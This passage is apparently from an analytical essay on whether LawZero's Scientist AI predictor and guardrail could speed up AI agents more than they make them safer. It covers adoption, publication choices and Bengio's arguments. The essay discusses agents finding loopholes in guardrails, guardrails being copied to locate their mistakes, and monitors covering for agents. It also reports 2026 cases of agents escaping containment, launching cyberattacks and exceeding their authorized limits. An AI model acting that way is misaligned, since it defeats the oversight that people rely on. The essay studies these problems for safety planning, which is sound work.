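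| Causal world models | Low now, perhaps high for research agents | Poor | Unknown |
| Calibration | Moderate, higher for long tasks | Good | No loss of accuracy in early tests |

Amortized inference is the most similar to RLHF, and agent researchers have already adopted GFlowNet methods. Its main weakness is that its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning shrank as models grew.

Calibration is also easy to adopt because a company only has to change the reward, but leaderboards that count only correct answers may slow adoption.

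**Causal world models** are the least likely to spread soon, because they would require new data and probably a model trained from scratch.

LawZero's work probably makes the least difference for the two methods that would spread most easily, because OpenAI is already working on calibration and Moonshot's training target closely resembles that of GFlowNets.

Three past cases are a small sample, and people discuss them partly because their results were striking. The scores can also change quickly. In 2017, RLHF would have scored poorly on product value because researchers were using it to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Christiano tried it on a language model that year, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Five years later, RLHF helped produce ChatGPT. If LawZero releases a convenient tool for labelling data, or shows that a causal model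 makes a research agent much better, the low scores for causal world models will be out of date.

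## When would the safety gain outweigh the acceleration?

Premise 5 is that if LawZero's work helps companies build stronger agents sooner, the safety it adds would not make up for this. Whether that is true depends mostly on which parts of the work companies adopt, which LawZero can partly control by choosing what to release.

### The competitiveness dilemma

LawZero first presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, which seems to create a dilemma. If the predictor is good enough to replace agents, companies will want to put it inside their agents. If it is too weak to improve an agent, it is also too weak to replace one, and LawZero will have spent its money on a system few people use.

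This argument assumes that the same qualities make a predictor useful to everyone. But a slow, expensive predictor could be valuable to scientists and nearly useless to most agents. A drug company planning a trial that costs tens of millions of dollars could easily wait ten minutes and pay $50 for one reliable probability. An agent that compares three options at each of 500 steps would need 1,500 such answers. They would cost $75,000 and, even if the agent asked about all three options at once, take about three and a half days. This difference might not last, because a company could train a faster network to imitate the slow predictor's answers.

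A guardrail can also be useful without being a good planner. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic had chosen its model Mythos to monitor Mythos because it was smarter than the other candidates. He thought even a much less intelligent guardrail would help if developers had built it differently, because it would be less likely to cover up for the agent. Bengio agreed, although he has also said that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it checks. A weaker guardrail could still catch careless actions, but a capable agent trying to get past it would probably succeed.

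A system also doesn't have to outperform agents to replace them, because the law can change which product makes more money. Suppose an agent earns its maker $10 million a year and has a 2% chance each year of doing $300 million of damage. A less capable system earns $6 million a year, with a 0.2% chance of the same damage. The agent is more profitable if the victims bear the cost. But if the law makes the maker pay, expected damages reduce the agent's annual profit to $4 million and the safer system's to $5.4 million.

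Liability has limits, though, because victims have to trace the damage to the company, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Bengio thinks governments are reluctant to regulate because they fear their own companies will fall behind. He expects regulation to become much easier once someone demonstrates a safe way to build competent AI. If he is right, Scientist AI must perform well enough to reassure governments, but it doesn't have to outperform the best agents.

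The dilemma also leaves out a worse possibility: the work could improve agents without replacing any of them. For example, labelled training data might make agents harder to trick and easier to sell, while the full Scientist AI remained too expensive to build.

### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology but can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended trying to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

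Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend early support for technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it. One of their examples is low-emission energy, which governments supported before it could compete with fossil fuels on price.

Canada and Germany are doing something similar for LawZero. But a better predictor might make an agent more capable, whereas a better solar panel doesn't make a coal power station more powerful. So we can't classify the predictor as safe or dangerous without knowing how people will use it.

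Speeding up agents is harmful mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. Researchers have less time to find safety methods, and governments have less time to pass laws. The program reduces risk overall if

share of risk covered × reduction in that risk > months lost × value of a month

The share of risk covered is the fraction of the total risk that comes from builders who adopt the safeguards. The value of a month is the fraction of the risk that one more month of preparation would remove.

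Suppose each month of acceleration increases the danger by 1%, and a guardrail removes 20% of the danger from any agent it checks. In the earlier example of a major breakthrough, companies that adopted the method ended up 12 months ahead, which would increase the danger by 12%. To make up for this, the guardrail would have to check agents that account for more than 60% of the danger. The modest improvement put companies only 0.9 months ahead, so checking agents that account for just over 4.5% would be enough.

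Nobody knows the true values, but the calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total danger, which Bengio declines to give. If a month of preparation removes 1% of the chance of catastrophe, the result is the same whether that chance is 1% or 30%.

Losing a few months to faster agent development would do no harm if nobody would have used the time, but it could matter a great deal if governments were about to require safety tests. LawZero also needs time, because Bengio expects the agentic Scientist AI to take "more years than months". If agents are developed faster, they could arrive before LawZero has finished its safest design.

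In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned for this uncertainty with an approach they called "anytime preparedness". They work on quick, modest safeguards alongside the ambitious design, so that something will be ready whenever dangerous agents arrive. This makes a shorter schedule less harmful, but the early safeguards would have weaker guarantees.

### Who adopts what

A builder who uses the predictor without the guardrail gets any gain in speed but no check on the agent's actions, whereas using both also adds safety. The predictor might still give more honest answers than the model it replaced, which could make the agent's reasoning easier to trust, but no guardrail would limit how the agent acted on that reasoning.

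A builder who adds a guardrail to an agent can still combine the two badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately by reinforcement learning could find loopholes in its guardrail, especially if it learned which actions the guardrail had rejected. He called a fully adversarial contest between the two "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. In his agentic design, one network would both choose actions and estimate harm, and its training would keep it from relying on actions whose harm it couldn't estimate well.

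The table shows the change in danger for each kind of adopter. It assumes that training the two parts together removes 50% of the danger, and that adding a guardrail to a separately trained agent removes 20%. All of these figures are invented.

| What all builders adopt | After a modest improvement | After a major breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor and guardrail, trained together | −49% | −38% |
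| Predictor, with a guardrail added to a separately trained agent | −19% | −8% |
| Predictor only | +1% | +12% |

Builders will differ in how careful they are, and the careless ones matter most. Suppose four careful companies each account for 10% of the danger, and a fifth, reckless company accounts for the other 60%. If only the careful companies add the guardrail, it removes 20% of their 40% share, or 8% of the total danger. After a major breakthrough that all five companies use, the total danger would still rise by 4%.

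LawZero could therefore report high adoption while the world became less safe. A law requiring the reckless company to use a guardrail could do more good than persuading all four careful companies to use one.

### Would a trusted guardrail put more agents into use?

A trusted guardrail could also speed up agent development by persuading cautious companies to use more agents, as in the earlier bank example. Bengio and colleagues described this as a benefit in 2025, writing that guardrails would protect people from unsafe agents by "enabling their safe deployment".

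More deployment can cancel out the benefit of better checking. Suppose a company's current monitor misses 40% of harmful actions and LawZero's guardrail misses 20%. The company would use its agent for 60 of 100 possible jobs with the current monitor, and for all 100 with the guardrail. If the agent attempts one harmful action in each job, 24 harmful actions get through with the current monitor and 20 with the guardrail, so the guardrail still reduces harmful actions despite the extra deployment.

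But companies probably hold back in the jobs where mistakes would be worst. If a harmful action in the other 40 jobs does three times as much damage, the total damage rises from 24 units to 36. This is a concern for LawZero because its early customers are likely to include banks and armed forces.

The usual reply is that companies will deploy their agents anyway, with weaker checks. If the company in the example would have used its agent for all 100 jobs without the guardrail, adding it would halve the damage. This reply fits LawZero's plans fairly well, since Be Giant reports that LawZero's guardrail will monitor systems already on the market, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

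Events in 2026 partly contradict the reply. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio described agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

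A guardrail is meant to keep an agent within those limits. If OpenAI had had a guardrail it trusted, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra on time. It might also have paused training for a shorter time, which would have sped up agent development directly.

On the other hand, OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to its first customers two days after classifying it as a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI restricted what the public version would do but didn't wait for a guardrail with mathematical guarantees. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

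So companies sometimes pause, but usually not for long, and competition pushes them to resume. If a guardrail let a company skip a two-week pause, the world would lose half a month of preparation. By the earlier calculation, that adds 0.5% more danger, much less than the 20% the guardrail was assumed to remove. The added danger could be greater if companies do their most useful safety work during pauses, and it would be greater still if a guardrail let them release a model they would otherwise have abandoned.

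The worst case is a guardrail that people trust more than they should. A company such as a bank might remove its human reviewers because the guardrail has a mathematical safety case, without realizing that the case covers only a Predictor trained in a particular way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably won't apply to the first rough versions because they won't meet all the conditions, though he thinks they will probably be safe enough for a guardrail.

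Bengio expects early guardrails to prevent accidents, which would give LawZero more time to finish the agentic design. The guardrails wouldn't slow agent companies down, and if those companies responded by taking bigger risks, LawZero might gain no time.

### What LawZero could withhold

LawZero can make the good outcomes more likely by choosing what to release and who gets it. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* suggests that AI researchers could learn from how laboratories that handle dangerous germs sort their work into safety levels with different precautions. AI researchers could similarly publish harmless results freely and restrict the dangerous ones.

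Every restriction has costs:

| Option | Outside scrutiny | Recruitment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the theory but not the training methods | Others can check the proofs, but not whether a system meets their conditions | Small cost, because researchers can still publish theory | Companies can't easily reproduce the results |
| Offer the guardrail only as an online service | Others can test its answers but can't study the network | Small cost | Some customers won't send private data to LawZero |
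| Share with selected partners | Only the partners can check | Moderate cost, because few people see the work | Strong among partners and weak elsewhere |
| License with conditions | Licensees can check everything | Small cost | Some companies will refuse the conditions |
| Delay publication | Nobody outside can check until the delay ends | High cost, because researchers have no papers to show | Safety methods also arrive later |

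Keeping the training methods secret would withhold the part of the research that matters most to agent builders. Only the training objective and the data format are new, so an engineer who had both could probably reproduce the rest. But the safety case depends on how LawZero trains the Predictor, so outsiders who couldn't see the training would have to trust LawZero's claim that the guarantees applied. LawZero could reduce this problem by letting independent auditors examine the methods in confidence.

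Secrecy would also become less effective once LawZero had shown good results. If it announced that a small model trained with its method beat an ordinary one, other companies would know that the idea was worth pursuing and could start from the published theory. Withholding the method might then delay them by only a few months.

An online service would keep the guardrail in place and let LawZero limit which questions the service answers. If it returned only "allowed" or "blocked" for a fixed list of harms, it would be of little use for planning. Customers would have to be prevented from changing the list, because one who defined "harm" as failing to finish the job could use the guardrail as a planner.

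This wouldn't stop copying entirely. A customer whose agents submitted 10,000 actions a day would collect over 3.6 million labelled examples in a year. It could use them to train an imitation of the guardrail and, as Bengio warned, to find the guardrail's mistakes. But a copy that could only recognize harmful actions would help agents much less than a general predictor would.

**Sharing with selected partners** works only as long as all of them keep the secret. If each of ten partners has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Giving a major advance to a handful of governments or companies could also increase the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours is probably an even more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI.

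A licence could require companies to keep the guardrail and forbid them from training the Predictor by reinforcement learning. LawZero would need the right to inspect their training, because it couldn't detect most violations from outside. A licence for code or a trained model wouldn't stop a company from rebuilding the system from published mathematics, so LawZero would have the most bargaining power over work it hadn't yet released.

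**Delay** is the simplest option. If other researchers would discover a method nine months after LawZero, publishing it three months late cuts the head start it gives agent developers from nine months to six. Delay is most useful when LawZero has a method that improves agents but hasn't finished the guardrail that should go with it. Once the guardrail is finished, withholding it would mostly postpone the safety benefit.

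Delaying publication or keeping research secret would make it harder for LawZero to hire. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his students worry about their careers, and that safety jobs pay less than jobs at the leading companies. Researchers who accept a lower salary at a nonprofit may still expect to publish papers. If they couldn't publish at LawZero, some of the people it needs might join companies that build agents instead.

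LawZero can also withhold something now and publish it later, but it can't take it back once it's published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. Once developers release one, they can't contain it, and others can retrain it to bypass its safeguards. The paper recommends responsible openness, with tiered release as one of its themes, over a simple choice between open and closed.

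### What LawZero has done so far

The nonprofit LawZero has mostly favoured openness. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it announced that it was publishing its whole argument for the Predictor's safety, including the proofs and proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Other researchers can check the theory for mistakes and could run some of the experiments, but agent builders can also read the published work.

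The planned releases of the contextualization pipeline and an early guardrail follow the same pattern. Agent builders would probably learn little from a small guardrail, but they could use the pipeline on its own, so its release deserves more thought.

THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero would start with open-source models and then scale up through partnerships with governments or research institutions. This suggests that access to the largest systems might be more limited than to the early ones. But LawZero doesn't seem to have published rules for deciding what to withhold, or said whether it has ever withheld a result because it might help people build agents.

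LawZero's funding could put it under conflicting pressures. LawZero says its board and advisory council will protect its commitment to developing AI as a global public good. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, it chose to be a nonprofit so that markets and governments couldn't pressure it into compromising on safety. But governments now provide most of its money. Canada's AI minister says in LawZero's funding announcement that the work will ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms".

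Bengio told 80,000 Hours that countries with more reliable AI would have leverage in international negotiations. AI gives a country this leverage only if other countries can't already download it. If Canada and Germany came to see Scientist AI as a source of leverage, they might want LawZero to publish less. Publishing less could slow the spread of Scientist AI to agent builders, but it could also keep the safeguards from countries that need them.

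The board could settle these questions in advance by deciding which kinds of results need review before publication and asking outsiders to review them. Bengio gave a good reason to use outsiders when he said that everyone, including him, wants to feel good about their work, which creates a bias. He was explaining why people at AI companies are too optimistic about safety, but the same bias could just as easily lead researchers at LawZero to underestimate how much their work helps agents.

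### Bengio's replies

Bengio defends the program mainly by arguing that nobody knows which approach to safety will work, so researchers should try several. He describes the companies' method as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers fix one kind of bad behaviour after another while the models get better at hiding it. He doesn't claim that this will fail or that his own approach will succeed, but he thinks it would be foolish to rely on either alone when another can be tried for a fraction of what the companies spend.

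Suppose the companies' approach has a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe and LawZero's has an independent 20% chance. The chance that both fail is 32%, compared with 40% for the companies' approach alone.

But the argument works only if LawZero doesn't reduce the companies' chances too much. If faster agents cut those chances from 60% to 55%, the overall chance of failure would be 36%, and LawZero would still be worth having. If the companies' chances fell to 50%, LawZero would make no difference, and below that it would do harm. If LawZero's own chance of success were only 5%, a drop of just over two percentage points in the companies' chances would cancel the benefit. The two approaches also may not be independent, since a shortage of time could make both fail.

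Wiblin described why most safety researchers prefer to improve the companies' methods. They might think that fixing the worst problems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, while a much better approach could remove only the last 10 points. Bengio replied that people should do both, and he is right that a 10% risk is still far too high. But as the companies' own methods improve, LawZero has less danger left to remove, so a smaller acceleration would be enough to outweigh its contribution.

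Bengio also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should be careful when an action might be catastrophic and nobody knows how likely that is. He applies it to companies that build agents, but it also applies to LawZero if one of its methods could make those agents much stronger. Withholding a working guardrail could also lead to disaster, so the principle is a clearer argument for deciding carefully what to release than for either openness or secrecy.

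His other reply is that technical work also needs international agreements. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he proposed a simple treaty in which countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. They might meet the first promise by using Scientist AI or another method with strong safety assurances.

Such a treaty would address the problem of builders who take only the predictor, because the law could require a guardrail on every powerful agent. LawZero could also publish more with less risk if companies weren't free to discard the safeguards. But countries that distrust each other would need a way to verify compliance. Bengio says that changes to software or hardware could probably make this possible, and that too few people are working on it.

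Bengio hopes that a working safe system will persuade governments to regulate, so LawZero has to demonstrate its methods before the rules exist. In the meantime, only LawZero's own conditions would stop a company from using the predictor without the guardrail, and those conditions would not cover anything LawZero had already made public.
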